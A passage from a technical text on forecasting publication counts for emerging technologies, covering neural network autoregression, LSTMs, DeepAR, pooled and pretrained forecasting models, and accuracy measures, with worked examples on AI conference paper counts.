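| 7,875; 8,733; 12,121 | 14,399 | 2024 |
| 8,733; 12,121; 14,399 | 19,800 | 2025 |

An analyst at the end of 2022 would have had only the first three. The examples also overlap (the count for 2020 appears in four of them), so they contain less information than six separate observations would.

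A series of n counts gives n − p − H + 1 training examples, where p is the window length and H is the number of periods the network predicts at once. With a three-year window and three years to predict, the six counts up to 2022 give 6 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 example.

A longer input window puts more history into each training example but leaves fewer examples. Huo, Huo and Dong (2021), in *The Popularity Prediction of Scientific Topics Based on LSTM*, tried several lengths on topics in library and information science and got relatively good predictions with a four-year window. They predicted a popularity index that weights papers by journal impact factor, so the best length for plain counts may differ.

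### Neural network autoregression

The simplest network for this task is the neural network autoregression, or NNAR. An NNAR(p,k) model takes the last p counts as inputs and passes them through k hidden units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the inputs and bends the result:

ŷₜ = b₀ + Σvⱼ s(bⱼ + Σwᵢⱼyₜ₋ᵢ)

The outer sum runs over the k hidden units and the inner sum over the p lags. The weights wᵢⱼ and vⱼ and the constants b₀ and bⱼ come from training. The bend is the sigmoid function

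s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

which rises from 0 to 1 in the shape of an S. According to *Neural network models*, a section of a forecasting textbook, a model with no hidden units is equivalent to ARIMA(p,0,0) without the restrictions that keep the series stationary. For monthly counts, the analyst can add the count from the same month a year earlier as another input.

Like ARIMA(p,0,0), an NNAR model fitted to raw counts does no differencing, and the sigmoid creates a further problem for growing series. Take an NNAR(1,1), with one lag and one hidden unit, and measure papers in thousands:

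ŷₜ = −1 + 12s(−1.25 + 0.35yₜ₋₁)

These weights, picked by hand for illustration, reproduce all five conference counts from 2018 to 2022 to within 8 percent. Starting from the 2022 count, they forecast 9,310 papers for 2023, 9,580 for 2024 and 9,690 for 2025. The conferences accepted 19,800 papers in 2025. Since the sigmoid never exceeds 1, this network cannot forecast more than 11,000 papers. Extra hidden units would allow more bends in the curve, but the forecast would still have a ceiling.

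The analyst can avoid the ceiling by training the network on growth instead of levels. If the inputs and targets are yearly changes in the logarithm of the count, the network can forecast 30 percent growth year after year without leaving the range of the training data. Using changes leaves one fewer training example. The six counts up to 2022 give five log changes and, with one lag, four examples, the same as the number of weights in an NNAR(1,1).

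NNAR has no formula for a prediction interval, so software estimates one by simulating a thousand or so futures. In each simulation, it adds a random error to the first forecast, feeds the result back in as an input, and repeats this for each later period. The 95 percent interval for a period is the range that contains 95 percent of its simulated values. The textbook also shows a sunspot forecast that falls slightly below zero, and forecasts of publication counts can also fall below zero unless the analyst takes logarithms of the counts.

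### Recurrent networks and the LSTM cell

NNAR treats every window as a separate case and ignores the order of the counts inside it, except through the weight on each lag. A recurrent network processes the counts one at a time and carries a hidden state from each period to the next. The basic version, as Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, give it, is

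hₜ = s(Whₜ₋₁ + Vxₜ + b)

where xₜ is the input in period t, hₜ is the hidden state (a list of numbers, one per hidden unit), and W, V and b hold the weights and constants. The same weights apply in every period, so a longer series doesn't need a larger network.

Simple recurrent networks have trouble learning from distant periods. Training changes each weight according to its effect on the error, and the effect of a count from ten periods ago is a product of ten factors. If each factor is 0.5, the product is less than 0.001, so the old count barely changes the weights. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem.

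The long short-term memory (LSTM) cell reduces the problem by adding a separate memory state, cₜ, controlled by three gates. Each gate depends on the current input and the previous hidden state, and uses a sigmoid to keep its values between 0 (closed) and 1 (open).

The forget gate sets how much of the old memory to keep:

fₜ = s(W_f hₜ₋₁ + V_f xₜ + b_f)

The input gate sets how much new information to let in, and the candidate c̃ₜ is that new information:

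iₜ = s(W_i hₜ₋₁ + V_i xₜ + b_i)

c̃ₜ = tanh(W_c hₜ₋₁ + V_c xₜ + b_c)

The function tanh has the same shape as the sigmoid but runs from −1 to 1. The cell then updates its memory, multiplying unit by unit:

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜc̃ₜ

Finally, the output gate sets how much of the memory to pass on as the new hidden state:

oₜ = s(W_o hₜ₋₁ + V_o xₜ + b_o)

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ)

A last weighted sum turns the hidden state into a forecast.

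Suppose a cell with one hidden unit has a memory of 0.8, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.3 and a candidate of 0.5. The new memory is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.87. With an output gate of 0.6, the new hidden state is 0.6 × tanh(0.87) = 0.42. If the forget gate stayed at 0.9, about 35 percent of the original memory would remain after ten periods.

The memory update resembles exponential smoothing. If the forget gate were fixed at 0.6 and the input gate at 0.4, the memory would be an exponentially smoothed average of the candidates with α = 0.4. But in an LSTM the gates change with the data. A trained cell could discard its memory when a count jumps, which would suit a technology that has just started to grow quickly. It can learn to do this only if the training data contain such jumps.

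### Training

Before training, the analyst scales the counts to a similar size, using only the training data. A common method maps the smallest training count to 0 and the largest to 1. If the network is trained on the conference series up to 2022, the 2025 count becomes (19,800 − 2,445) / (8,733 − 2,445) = 2.76, far outside the training range. Dividing each window by its last count works better for growing topics. The first example in the table then has inputs of 0.45, 0.66 and 1 and a target of 1.17, so the network learns ratios that can apply to counts of any size.

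Monthly counts may also be seasonal. Hewamalage and colleagues found that recurrent networks can learn seasonality directly if all the series in a dataset have similar seasonal patterns. Otherwise, they recommend removing it before training.

Training starts from random weights and reduces a loss, usually the mean squared error:

L = (1/N)Σ(yₜ − ŷₜ)²

where N is the number of targets. At each step, the software computes how the loss would change with each weight w and moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

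w ← w − η ∂L/∂w

The learning rate η sets the size of each step. If it is too large, the weights overshoot good values, and if it is too small, training takes very long. Many programs also penalize large weights (weight decay), which makes the fitted function smoother.

A flexible network trained for long enough starts to fit the noise. The usual protection is early stopping, in which the analyst holds back some validation data and stops training once the error on them no longer falls. Hewamalage and colleagues held back a stretch at the end of each series, as long as the forecast horizon, and used it to choose the network's settings. They then retrained on the whole series, since the latest values are often the most relevant. For a three-year forecast from 2022, this method would hold back the conference counts for 2020 to 2022. The three remaining counts would fill one input window and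 leave no target to train on.

Because the starting weights are random, two runs on the same data can give different forecasts. The hand-picked NNAR(1,1) above has an RMSE of 311 papers on its five targets. Another set of weights, which keeps the hidden unit in the nearly straight middle of the sigmoid, has an RMSE of 319 but forecasts 11,400 papers for 2025 instead of 9,690. Five targets are too few to show which set is better. The standard remedy is to train perhaps 20 networks from different starting points and average their forecasts. Averaging evens out differences between runs, but it can't correct an error that all the networks share, such as a ceiling that is too low.

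To forecast more than one period ahead, the analyst can apply a one-step network repeatedly, using each forecast as an input for the next. The NNAR forecasts above work this way, so the forecast for 2024 uses the 2023 forecast of 9,310 papers, which is already 2,811 too low. A network trained on actual counts may also perform poorly when its inputs are its own forecasts. Alternatively, the network can have one output for each future period. This keeps its errors out of its inputs, but each training example then needs several future counts, so a short series yields fewer examples.

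### More weights than observations

An LSTM layer has four sets of weights, one for each of its three gates and one for the candidate. With d hidden units and one input, each set contains d² weights on the previous hidden state, d weights on the input and d constants. For ten hidden units, the four sets contain 4 × (100 + 10 + 10) = 480 weights and constants. The final weighted sum adds ten weights and a constant, for a total of 491.

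| Model | Weights to estimate |
|---|---|
| Random walk with drift | 1 |
| NNAR(1,1) | 4 |
| NNAR(3,2) | 11 |
| LSTM, 1 hidden unit | 14 |
| Basic recurrent network, 10 hidden units | 131 |
| LSTM, 10 hidden units | 491 |

Forty yearly counts are a long series in technology forecasting, but the ten-unit LSTM has about 12 weights for each count. Monthly counts barely help, because 40 years contain only 480 months, or about one observation per weight.

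A model with this many parameters can fit the training data almost perfectly and still forecast badly. For example, a polynomial with six coefficients passes exactly through all six conference counts from 2017 to 2022 but forecasts −278 papers for 2023. Neural networks rarely fail this badly because weight decay and early stopping limit how closely they fit the training data. These limits also mean that the number of weights overstates how flexible a trained network is, and that a large network doesn't always forecast worse than a small one. But when 491 weights are estimated from 40 observations, much of the forecast depends on the analyst's choice of starting weights, penalty and stopping point rather than on the technology's history.

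In the 1990s, Faraway and Chatfield fitted various neural networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers and compared them with ARIMA and Holt-Winters (*Time series forecasting with neural networks*). Some fits failed to converge or reached weights that were only locally the best, and a network that fitted well could forecast poorly. They concluded that it was unwise to apply such models blindly. Hewamalage and colleagues give the shortness of individual series as one reason neural networks did badly in earlier forecasting competitions. The main way to deal with short series is to train one network on many of them.

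### The World Economic Forum's technologies

*Predicting Future Promising Technologies Using LSTM* (2022) applied a far larger network to series of this length. Its search terms were the 40 names on the World Economic Forum's annual lists of ten emerging technologies for 2018 to 2021. The study counted US patents and Web of Science papers for each year from 1980 to 2021. The network used ten years of counts to predict the next three, and the final forecasts covered 2022 to 2024. The study excluded technologies with too few patents or papers, leaving 16 for the patent forecasts and 32 for the paper forecasts.

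The LSTM had two layers of 100 hidden units, which together have more than 120,000 weights. Each technology supplied 42 − 10 − 3 + 1 = 30 complete examples, so the 32 technologies supplied only 960. Training ran for 200 passes through the data with a learning rate of 0.001.

The study forecast growth in patents and papers for 13 technologies, including augmented reality, digital medicine, social robots, quantum sensing, green hydrogen and gene drives. It ranked them by absolute increase from 2021 to 2024, and augmented reality came first for both patents and papers. Under this ranking, a topic that went from 1,000 papers to 1,100 would place above one that went from 10 to 60, though an analyst looking for emergence would probably care more about the second.

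The reported average accuracy of 86.42 percent measures how closely the predictions matched counts from past years that also served as training data. To calculate it, the study scaled each series so that its highest count was 100, averaged the absolute differences between the actual and predicted values, and subtracted that average from 100. This formula tends to give high scores for new technologies, because their counts are close to zero for most of the period. Suppose a technology had no papers for 40 years, then 20 and 100 in the last two. A forecast of zero in every year would miss the whole rise and still score 97 percent. On the conference series, the naive forecast scores 89 percent by the same formula.

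The study reports no errors for its actual forecasts because it came out in September 2022, before any of the forecast years (2022 to 2024) had ended. Scoring them would mean repeating the same searches for those years and comparing the LSTM with a naive forecast. Even a good score would be modest evidence, since experts had already picked these technologies as promising, and most might have been expected to grow. According to the study, the model tends to underestimate when counts rise suddenly.

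### Popularity first, then novelty

Liang, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Combining deep neural network and bibliometric indicator for emerging research topic prediction*, took terms characteristic of a field as candidate topics and forecast for each one a popularity score that combines impact and growth. They then selected the novel topics from those they expected to be popular. This second step helps exclude old topics that are becoming popular again, which a forecast of growth alone would not do.

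Both LSTM and NNAR took nine features of each topic as inputs. Liang and colleagues compared them with five baselines on two datasets. LSTM and NNAR had the smallest errors in the popularity score, measured by RMSE and by mean absolute error, but LightGBM was a competitive baseline in ranking the topics. LightGBM builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

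The ranking measure, NDCG@20, uses the true scores of the 20 topics that a model ranks highest. It divides each score by log₂(rank + 1), adds the results, and divides the sum by the highest total that any order could achieve. A topic with a score of 10 adds 10 to the sum if it is ranked first but 5 if it is ranked third.

A model can have small errors and still rank topics in the wrong order. If three topics have true scores of 10, 11 and 30, forecasts of 11, 10 and 29 are each off by only 1 but reverse the first two. Forecasts of 5, 6 and 25 are each off by 5 but keep the right order. For a funding agency that can support 20 topics, the right order matters more than exact scores.

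Liang and colleagues also compared training one model on all topics with training separate models on groups of topics, and found no significant difference. They relied on a qualitative assessment and a preliminary look at the literature for the topics finally nominated as emerging. The machine-learning methods' nominations were more similar to each other than to those of a rule-based method. This could be because the machine-learning methods found the same real signal, or only because they learned from the same nine features.

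The neural networks forecast a composite score, so the results don't show that they forecast publication counts better than simpler models do. Novelty came from an indicator that the analysts applied afterwards, so no network predicted it.

### LSTMs in 2025 and 2026

Some recent studies keep the LSTM but change other parts of the method. *基于BERTopic和LSTM模型的新兴主题预测研究* ("Predicting emerging topics with BERTopic and LSTM", 2025), a Chinese study of data security, finds topics with BERTopic, which uses a language model to group texts by meaning. An LSTM then uses three years of data on each topic, including its paper and citation counts, to predict an emergence score for the next two years. The study describes its results as more reasonable than those of an older type of neural network and a support vector machine, but says the method can't predict topics that don't exist yet.

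In their study of wireless networks, Abolfadl and colleagues compared an LSTM with ARIMA, Prophet (which fits a trend and seasonal curves) and STL (which separates a series into trend, seasonality and remainder) on topic counts. They trained each model on the first 80 percent of the data and tested it on the rest. STL had the lowest error, with an RMSE of 36.76 papers. That is still considerable, about a fifth of the average of roughly 174 papers a year per topic. It is probably also a little too low, because they used the same test data to choose the best model and to measure its error.

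Abolfadl, Abla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCluster, AutoTopicModeling, AutoTrendAnalysis*, ran the same competition on computer science papers from arXiv, software engineering papers and papers from the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS). Their weekly, monthly and yearly forecasts for arXiv were inconsistent. The forecast for large language models was 8.31 papers for one week, 86.91 for one month and 2,604 for one year. Over a full year, the weekly figure would amount to 432 papers and the monthly figure to 1,043. The forecasts are for different dates, so growth may explain part of the gap, but an analyst would reach very different conclusions depending on which forecast they used. Several weekly forecasts were also slightly below zero.

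*PreScience* (2026), a newer benchmark for scientific forecasting, scores predictions of the change in a topic's share for 202 topics. Such changes were much harder to predict than the share itself in Ofer and colleagues' PubMed data. *PreScience* also covers 4,334 pairs of topics. A simple baseline, labelled "Mean", has an R² of −11.29 for single topics and −5.48 for pairs. A negative R² means that the forecasts had larger squared errors than always predicting the average of the actual changes would have had.

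## Training one model on many technologies

Three yearly publication counts give a neural network almost nothing to learn from, but they are enough inputs for a forecast if the network has already learned from older technologies how such counts usually continue. Forecasters call such a network a pooled model because it uses the same weights for many series.

### What a young technology can borrow

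Suppose an analyst has 20 yearly counts for each of 30 older technologies. If the model uses three years of counts to predict the next year's, each technology provides 17 training examples, for a total of 510. A technology with only three counts provides none because it has no fourth count to predict.

The AI conference data show how such borrowing works. At the end of 2024, retrieval-augmented generation had only two counts, 1 paper in 2023 and 22 in 2024. Adding the same number of papers again gives a forecast of 43 for 2025, and repeating the growth rate gives 484. Diffusion models had taken off a year earlier. Their growth on the log scale had slowed from 1.78 in 2023 to 0.81 in 2024, or 0.454 times the earlier figure. The log growth of retrieval-augmented generation in 2024 was 3.091, so if it slowed in the same way, the forecast for 2025 is

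22 × e^(0.454 × 3.091) ≈ 90

The actual count was 97. This success was partly luck, because the forecast would have been 65 if there had been 2 papers in 2023 instead of 1. The same slowdown would also have misled an analyst about language models. The number of papers with that phrase rose from just under 340 in 2022 to 944 in 2023, which leads to a forecast of about 1,850 for 2025, but the conferences accepted 3,720 that year.

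A real pool contains many technologies, so the peculiarities of each one matter less. But the model's forecasts still depend on which technologies the analyst includes. If the pool contains only technologies that became important, the model will learn that small topics usually grow. Ofer and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their 125 PubMed topics, which they chose from topics active today, probably missing some that had disappeared. A better pool would start from all the topics that were small in, say, 2005, including those that later faded.

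The analyst can also build separate pools for different kinds of technology. This makes the examples in each pool more relevant but leaves fewer of them. Liang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two approaches in their study of emerging topics.

### Using other topics as predictors

A pooled model shares its weights between topics but usually forecasts each topic from its own past. Another option is to add the past counts of other topics as inputs, which could help if, for example, papers on graph mining tend to increase before papers on social networks do.

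Researchers forecast how often topics would appear, using 6,122 papers published at four data-mining and machine-learning conferences from 2002 to 2010. They found 54 topics by looking for words that often occurred in the same sentence, and counted how often each appeared every year. They then forecast each topic with linear regressions on its own past counts and those of a few randomly chosen topics. They repeated this 100 times with different random choices and averaged the forecasts.

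A few extra topics helped. Six worked best with the set of 54 topics, and seven with a larger set of 133. Using all 54 gave worse results than any alternative. This is unsurprising, since a regression on one lag of every topic has 54 weights and a constant to fit, and nine years of data contain only eight pairs of successive years.

The random topics also worked better than the single topic most strongly correlated with the target. This is probably because averaging 100 different regressions cancelled some of their errors, while the forecasts that used all topics, or only the most correlated one, each came from a single regression. A random topic is unlikely to contain more useful information than a closely related one. The experiment is therefore better evidence for averaging forecasts than for using one topic to predict another.

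### How DeepAR works

*DeepAR* (Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus, 2017) describes a recurrent network trained on many series together, developed at Amazon to forecast product sales. Glavackij and colleagues later used it for arXiv categories. Like publication counts, sales are whole numbers, differ enormously in size between series, and often have a short history.

**Scaling.** The network divides each series by a scale factor ν, which is 1 plus the average count in the input window:

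ν = 1 + (1/n)Σyₜ

where n is the number of counts in the window. The added 1 prevents division by zero. Without scaling, a network that had learned from topics with hundreds of papers a month would have to learn separately what the same growth looks like in a topic with five.

**Encoding.** An LSTM reads the scaled counts in order and updates its hidden state after each one:

hₜ = LSTM(hₜ₋₁, yₜ₋₁/ν, xₜ)

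The extra inputs xₜ can be any facts the analyst will also know for future periods. Salinas and colleagues used the month or week, the product category, and the age of the series, measured from its first observation. Age could also help with technologies, because the network could learn that growth tends to slow after a certain number of years.

**Predicting a distribution.** The network turns the hidden state into two numbers, a and b, which set the mean μ and the clustering α of a probability distribution for the next count:

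μ = ν ln(1 + eᵃ)

α = ln(1 + eᵇ)/√ν

The function ln(1 + eᵃ) is always positive, so the predicted mean cannot fall below zero. For counts, Salinas and colleagues use the negative binomial distribution, which suits papers that arrive in clusters. Its variance is μ + αμ², where α is the same as 1/r in negative binomial autoregression.

The table compares two topics with the same pattern of growth. For both topics, the network's two outputs before rescaling, ln(1 + eᵃ) and ln(1 + eᵇ), are assumed to be 2 and 0.8.

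| | Small topic | Large topic |
|---|---|---|
| Last three monthly counts | 2, 3, 7 | 200, 300, 700 |
| Scale factor ν | 5 | 401 |
| Scaled inputs | 0.40, 0.60, 1.40 | 0.50, 0.75, 1.75 |
| Predicted mean μ | 10 | 802 |
| Clustering α | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Standard deviation | 6.8 | 163 |
| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 68% | 20% |

The same outputs therefore produce a much wider relative range for the small topic, as they should.

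**Sampling future paths.** To forecast several months ahead, the program draws a random count from the first month's distribution, feeds it back in as if it had been observed, and draws the next month's count from the resulting distribution. If the draw for the small topic is 14, the next input is 14/5 = 2.8. Repeating these steps through the last month of the forecast gives one possible future. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 of these for each forecast.

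These paths can be used to make estimates that separate monthly forecasts can't provide, such as the probability of reaching 300 papers over the next year. If 30 of the 200 paths contain at least 300 papers, the estimated probability is 15 percent. The draws in each path have to be kept together because a month with many papers makes another such month more likely. When Salinas and colleagues shuffled the draws between paths, the predicted ranges for nine-week totals became less reliable.

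### Training DeepAR on small topics

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the observed counts in all the series as probable as possible. The training examples are windows cut from different points in each series. Some windows begin before a product existed and have zeros for those periods, so that the network learns how new products start. The same could be done for technologies if the zeros represent an absence of papers rather than a gap in the database.

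Salinas and colleagues select training windows with a probability proportional to ν, because a few products account for a large part of sales and the network would otherwise seldom see them. This would be a poor choice for detecting emergence, because with the two topics in the table, training would use the large one about 80 times as often as the small one. An analyst looking for new technologies should select topics with equal probability, or even favour the small ones.

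Of the five datasets in the study, monthly sales of 1,046 car parts most resemble publication counts. The network trained on 42 months of sales and forecast the next eight. Its loss, which measures the error in the predicted distribution, was on average 6 percent lower than that of the best earlier method, a negative binomial autoregression. Automatic exponential smoothing had a loss 23 percent higher than the autoregression's.

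Most of the advantage over exponential smoothing seems to have come from the choice of distribution. A similar pooled network that assumed normally distributed errors had a loss 19 percent above the benchmark, hardly better than exponential smoothing. A version with a negative binomial distribution, but without DeepAR's scaling and sampling, had a loss 1 percent below the benchmark. For small publication counts, an analyst may gain more by choosing a suitable distribution than by pooling. On weekly sales of 534,884 Amazon products, whose sales volumes varied far more, DeepAR's loss was 15 percent below that of the best earlier method.

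Salinas and colleagues consider DeepAR suitable for datasets with only a few hundred series. Their smallest dataset had 370 series, each with months of hourly data. Studies of research topics often have fewer and much shorter series, such as 125 yearly series in PubMed. *Forecasting*, a broad review from 2020, describes getting reliable uncertainty estimates from neural networks as an open problem when there are only a few series.

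### Five-year forecasts for PubMed topics

Pooling doesn't require a neural network. In the version of their study published in *Heliyon* in 2024, Ofer and colleagues trained one boosted-tree model, the same type as LightGBM, on data from 1979 to 2019 for all 125 topics. They used it to predict each topic's share of PubMed five years ahead.

The inputs included a topic's latest share, its recent changes and its average share five to ten years earlier. Ofer and colleagues added the number of patents, the year the topic first appeared, and the balance between review articles and original research. Reviews were among the most useful predictors. A high proportion of reviews often came before a topic declined, perhaps because researchers write reviews once a field has matured.

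They also used a language model to convert each topic's name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This could help the trees learn that laboratory methods, which newer methods can replace, behave differently from parts of the brain, which researchers will always be able to study.

The table compares the models with a baseline that uses only the lagged value. Shares are in papers per 100,000, and errors in the percentage change are in percentage points.

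| Model | R² for share | Mean error in share | R² for percentage change | Median error in percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagged value | 0.973 | 113.8 | 0.004 | 83.4 |
| Linear regression | 0.974 | 101.2 | 0.03 | 66.2 |
| Boosted trees | 0.981 | 75.6 | 0.306 | 18.5 |
| Boosted trees with topic names | 0.991 | 58.5 | 0.447 | 15.1 |

The figures for percentage change are more informative. The best model explained 45 percent of the variation in change and correctly predicted whether a topic would rise or fall in 88 percent of cases. The baseline for predicting direction was 70 percent, because most topics rose.

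The median error in percentage change fell by 82 percent from the baseline to the best model, but the RMSE, which weights large errors heavily, fell by only 26 percent, from 290 to 216. The best model evidently predicts most topics well and a few very badly. Those few probably include sudden surges, which matter most in a study of emergence.

Two features of the test may make the scores higher than they would be in practice. A forecast made in 2010 for 2015 can use only outcomes known by 2010, so a fair test needs a gap of about five years between the outcomes used in training and those used in testing. The methods section describes splits that move forward in time but doesn't mention such a gap. Ofer and colleagues also warn that the language model learned from text written up to 2018, so the numbers for a topic's name could contain hints about its later success.

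Ofer and colleagues also trained the models on some topics and tested them on others. The R² for share was 0.92 for linear regression, 0.86 for boosted trees and 0.75 for boosted trees with topic names. The names had helped with familiar topics but made these forecasts worse, which is a reason for some caution about using them. The trees still had a smaller mean error than linear regression (134 against 268), so their lower R² came from very large errors on some topics. Ofer and colleagues consider the test on later years of familiar topics more relevant, but the test on unfamiliar topics is closer to the real task for a technology that has only just appeared.

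They also tried statistical forecasting models and neural networks without trees. They report that these were significantly less accurate and less stable, but they don't show the results, so readers can't tell which models they tried, how carefully they tuned them, or how large the difference was.

### Pretrained forecasting models

Pretrained forecasting models extend pooling to almost any kind of data. A company trains a large network on many unrelated series, such as electricity use, traffic and retail sales, and releases the model. An analyst then enters a technology's past publication counts and gets a forecast without further training, which forecasters call zero-shot use.

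Most of these models are transformers, the type of network behind language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a forecasting model of this type first has to turn numbers into tokens. Chen and Wang describe two common ways to do this.

Chronos, a model from Amazon, originally scaled the values and assigned each one to a bin, a narrow range of numbers with its own token. Forecasting then works like predicting the next word. Bins make the numbers less precise. For example, dividing the conference counts by their 2017 to 2022 average of 5,749 gives 1.52 for 2022. With bins 0.1 wide, the model could not distinguish the 2022 count from any other between about 8,620 and 9,200. The highest bin also limits the forecast, which could matter for a technology that grows many times over.

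Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai instead group consecutive values into patches and convert each patch into a list of numbers, which serves as one token. With patches of 12 months, three years of monthly counts become three tokens. This keeps the exact values, shortens the sequence, and lets each token represent a piece of the curve instead of a single point.

The transformer then combines the tokens by a method called attention. It computes a score sᵢ for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

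aᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σe^(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention computes new weights from each window of data, whereas an ARIMA model applies the same weights to every window. A model with attention could therefore give more weight to recent patches when a series has just begun to rise. For publication counts, this depends on whether its training data contained similar rises.

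### Results on GIFT-Eval

The GIFT-Eval benchmark compares forecasting models on 97 tasks from different fields. For each task, it divides a model's loss by that of the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the values from the last season. The model's score is the geometric mean of these ratios. Lower is better, and the seasonal naive forecast scores 1. Chen and Wang give the following results, downloaded in July 2026.

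| Model | How it was trained | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | No training | 1.000 |
| Automatic ARIMA | On the series itself | 0.912 |
| DeepAR | On the dataset in the task | 0.853 |
| N-BEATS, another neural network | On the dataset in the task | 0.816 |
| Moirai-2.0 | Pretrained | 0.516 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 0.490 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 0.485 |

Chronos-2's score is 41 percent lower than that of N-BEATS, although N-BEATS trained on the data in each task. This is good evidence that broad pretraining helps with forecasting in general.

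The size of the gap is uncertain for two reasons. The benchmark replaces the results of statistical models that run too long with the seasonal naive forecast, and the published files don't show where this happened, so ARIMA's true score could be better. The loss also depends on how well a model predicts the range of outcomes, and some of the older neural networks may have supplied only a single number for each period, which would put them at a disadvantage however accurate that number was.

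An average also hides variation between tasks. If a model's loss is a tenth of the naive forecast's on one task and twice the naive forecast's on another, the geometric mean of the two ratios is √(0.1 × 2) = 0.45. The model would rank first in this table but would be a bad choice for the second task.

### Whether the model has already seen the answer

A pretrained model can appear accurate because its training data contained the values it has to predict. The developers of all three models report no such leakage on GIFT-Eval. Chen and Wang found that Chronos-2 leaves out the test portions of datasets that overlap with the benchmark, while Moirai-2.0 trained on earlier values from the benchmark's own series. That is legitimate, but Moirai's score partly reflects training on those series, and it would not have trained on a new technology's publication counts. Chen and Wang add that these findings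 rest on the available documentation, not on an independent audit of the complete training data.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Evidence Behind Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasting* that "zero-shot" only means that a model's weights stay fixed for the new series. Zero-shot models can still draw on very different information. A forecasting model uses patterns learned from other series, a language model uses the text it was trained on, and a retrieval system looks up similar series while making the forecast. Kong and colleagues want benchmarks to rank these separately and to state what information each model could use.

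A language model asked today to forecast the number of CRISPR papers from 2012 onward might predict rapid growth because it has read that CRISPR succeeded. Removing the topic's name would help, but the model could still recognise a well-known series of numbers. The safest test is to forecast counts of papers published after the model's training ended.

### Cloud servers and student numbers

A pretrained model with a high average score can still forecast poorly on a new kind of data. In *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data*, Toner, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six pretrained models on five-minute counts of requests to Huawei's cloud servers, using four regions and three forecast horizons. The seasonal naive forecast was more accurate than every pretrained model in all 12 comparisons, and TimesFM's error was typically about twice that of the seasonal naive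 forecast.

Moving Moirai's input window by one five-minute step could turn a reasonable forecast into an erratic one. VisionTS, the most accurate pretrained model, did well mainly because it nearly copied the last day of data, as the naive forecast does.

These results have limited relevance to publication counts. Server requests follow a strong daily cycle with sharp spikes, which favours a forecast that repeats the previous day. The six models date from 2024 or earlier, and Toner and colleagues used small versions of Chronos and Moirai, so the newer models on GIFT-Eval might do better. Even so, analysts need to compare any pretrained model with a naive forecast on their own kind of data.

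Series of yearly student numbers are closer in length to series of publication counts. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga, 2026) forecasts the number of new students at one university, with separate series for domestic and international students. Each series has 19 values, from 2007 to 2025. The paper compares ten versions of Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM with ARIMA and the naive forecast, always predicting one year ahead from earlier data.

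Two pretrained models came first, Chronos-Bolt-Tiny for domestic students and Moirai-Small for international students. Each is the smallest version in its family, so larger models brought no benefit here. With so little data, these rankings could easily be due to chance. If all 12 methods were equally good, one of the ten pretrained models would still come first in a given series 83 percent of the time.

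Extra information had mixed effects. Data on Google searches for the university improved Moirai-Base's forecasts for international students but worsened Moirai-Small's. For domestic students, Jetwiriyanon and colleagues added a yearly score for the pressure on the university, which language models assigned from documents about each year. The score improved the forecasts of Chronos-Bolt but worsened those of TimesFM and ARIMA. The researchers instructed the language models to use only evidence from the year in question, but the models had already learned about the pandemic when they scored 2020, so hindsight may have influenced the scores.

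Some pretrained models may also be poorly suited to short series. The version of TimesFM in this study processes its input in patches of 32 values, so 19 yearly counts don't fill one patch. With monthly counts, less than three years of data would be enough to fill one.

Neither study tested publication counts, and GIFT-Eval's average over 97 tasks doesn't show how well the models would forecast them. The number of papers on diffusion models grew tenfold in two years, far faster than student numbers grow at an established university. A direct test could take monthly counts for several hundred topics, including ones that faded, and compare the pretrained models with a naive forecast, a random walk with drift and a pooled model trained only on publication counts. Comparison with the pooled model would show whether pretraining on data such as traffic and electricity use helps a network forecast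 technologies in ways that training on older technologies does not.

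## How accuracy is measured

A test on several hundred topics produces thousands of forecast errors. To compare models, an analyst has to summarize these errors in a few numbers, and the choice of summary can change which model ranks first.

### Five measures

The error in period t is the actual count minus the forecast, eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ. For n errors in the test data, the mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean square error are

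MAE = (1/n)Σ|eₜ|

RMSE = √((1/n)Σeₜ²)

Both are in papers. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1 and 7 papers have an MAE of 4 and an RMSE of 5. The mean absolute percentage error divides each error by the actual count:

MAPE = (100/n)Σ(|eₜ|/yₜ)

The mean absolute scaled error divides the MAE by the average one-step error of the naive forecast on the T training counts:

MASE = MAE / [(1/(T − 1))Σ|yₜ − yₜ₋₁|]

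*Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* (Hyndman and Koehler, 2005) proposed MASE as the standard measure for comparing accuracy across many series. For monthly counts, the analyst can replace the previous month's count, yₜ₋₁, with the count from the same month a year earlier, as *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) does.

Out-of-sample R² compares squared errors with those of a benchmark:

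R² = 1 − Σeₜ²/Σbₜ²

where bₜ is the benchmark's error in the same period. A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the benchmark scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Some studies use the naive forecast as the benchmark. Others use the mean of the test data, which no one could have known at the forecast origin.

### Scoring the conference series

The table shows scores for three of the forecasts made from the 2022 total: the naive forecast, linear drift (1,257.6 more papers each year) and drift on logarithms (29 percent growth each year). The actual totals in the forecast years were 12,121, 14,399 and 19,800.

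| Forecast | Error in 2023 | Error in 2024 | Error in 2025 | MAE | RMSE | MAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3,388 | 5,666 | 11,067 | 6,707 | 7,440 | 41% | 5.3 |
| Linear drift | 2,130 | 3,151 | 7,294 | 4,192 | 4,749 | 25% | 3.3 |
| Drift on logarithms | 856 | −133 | 1,055 | 681 | 788 | 4% | 0.5 |

For the naive forecast, the arithmetic is

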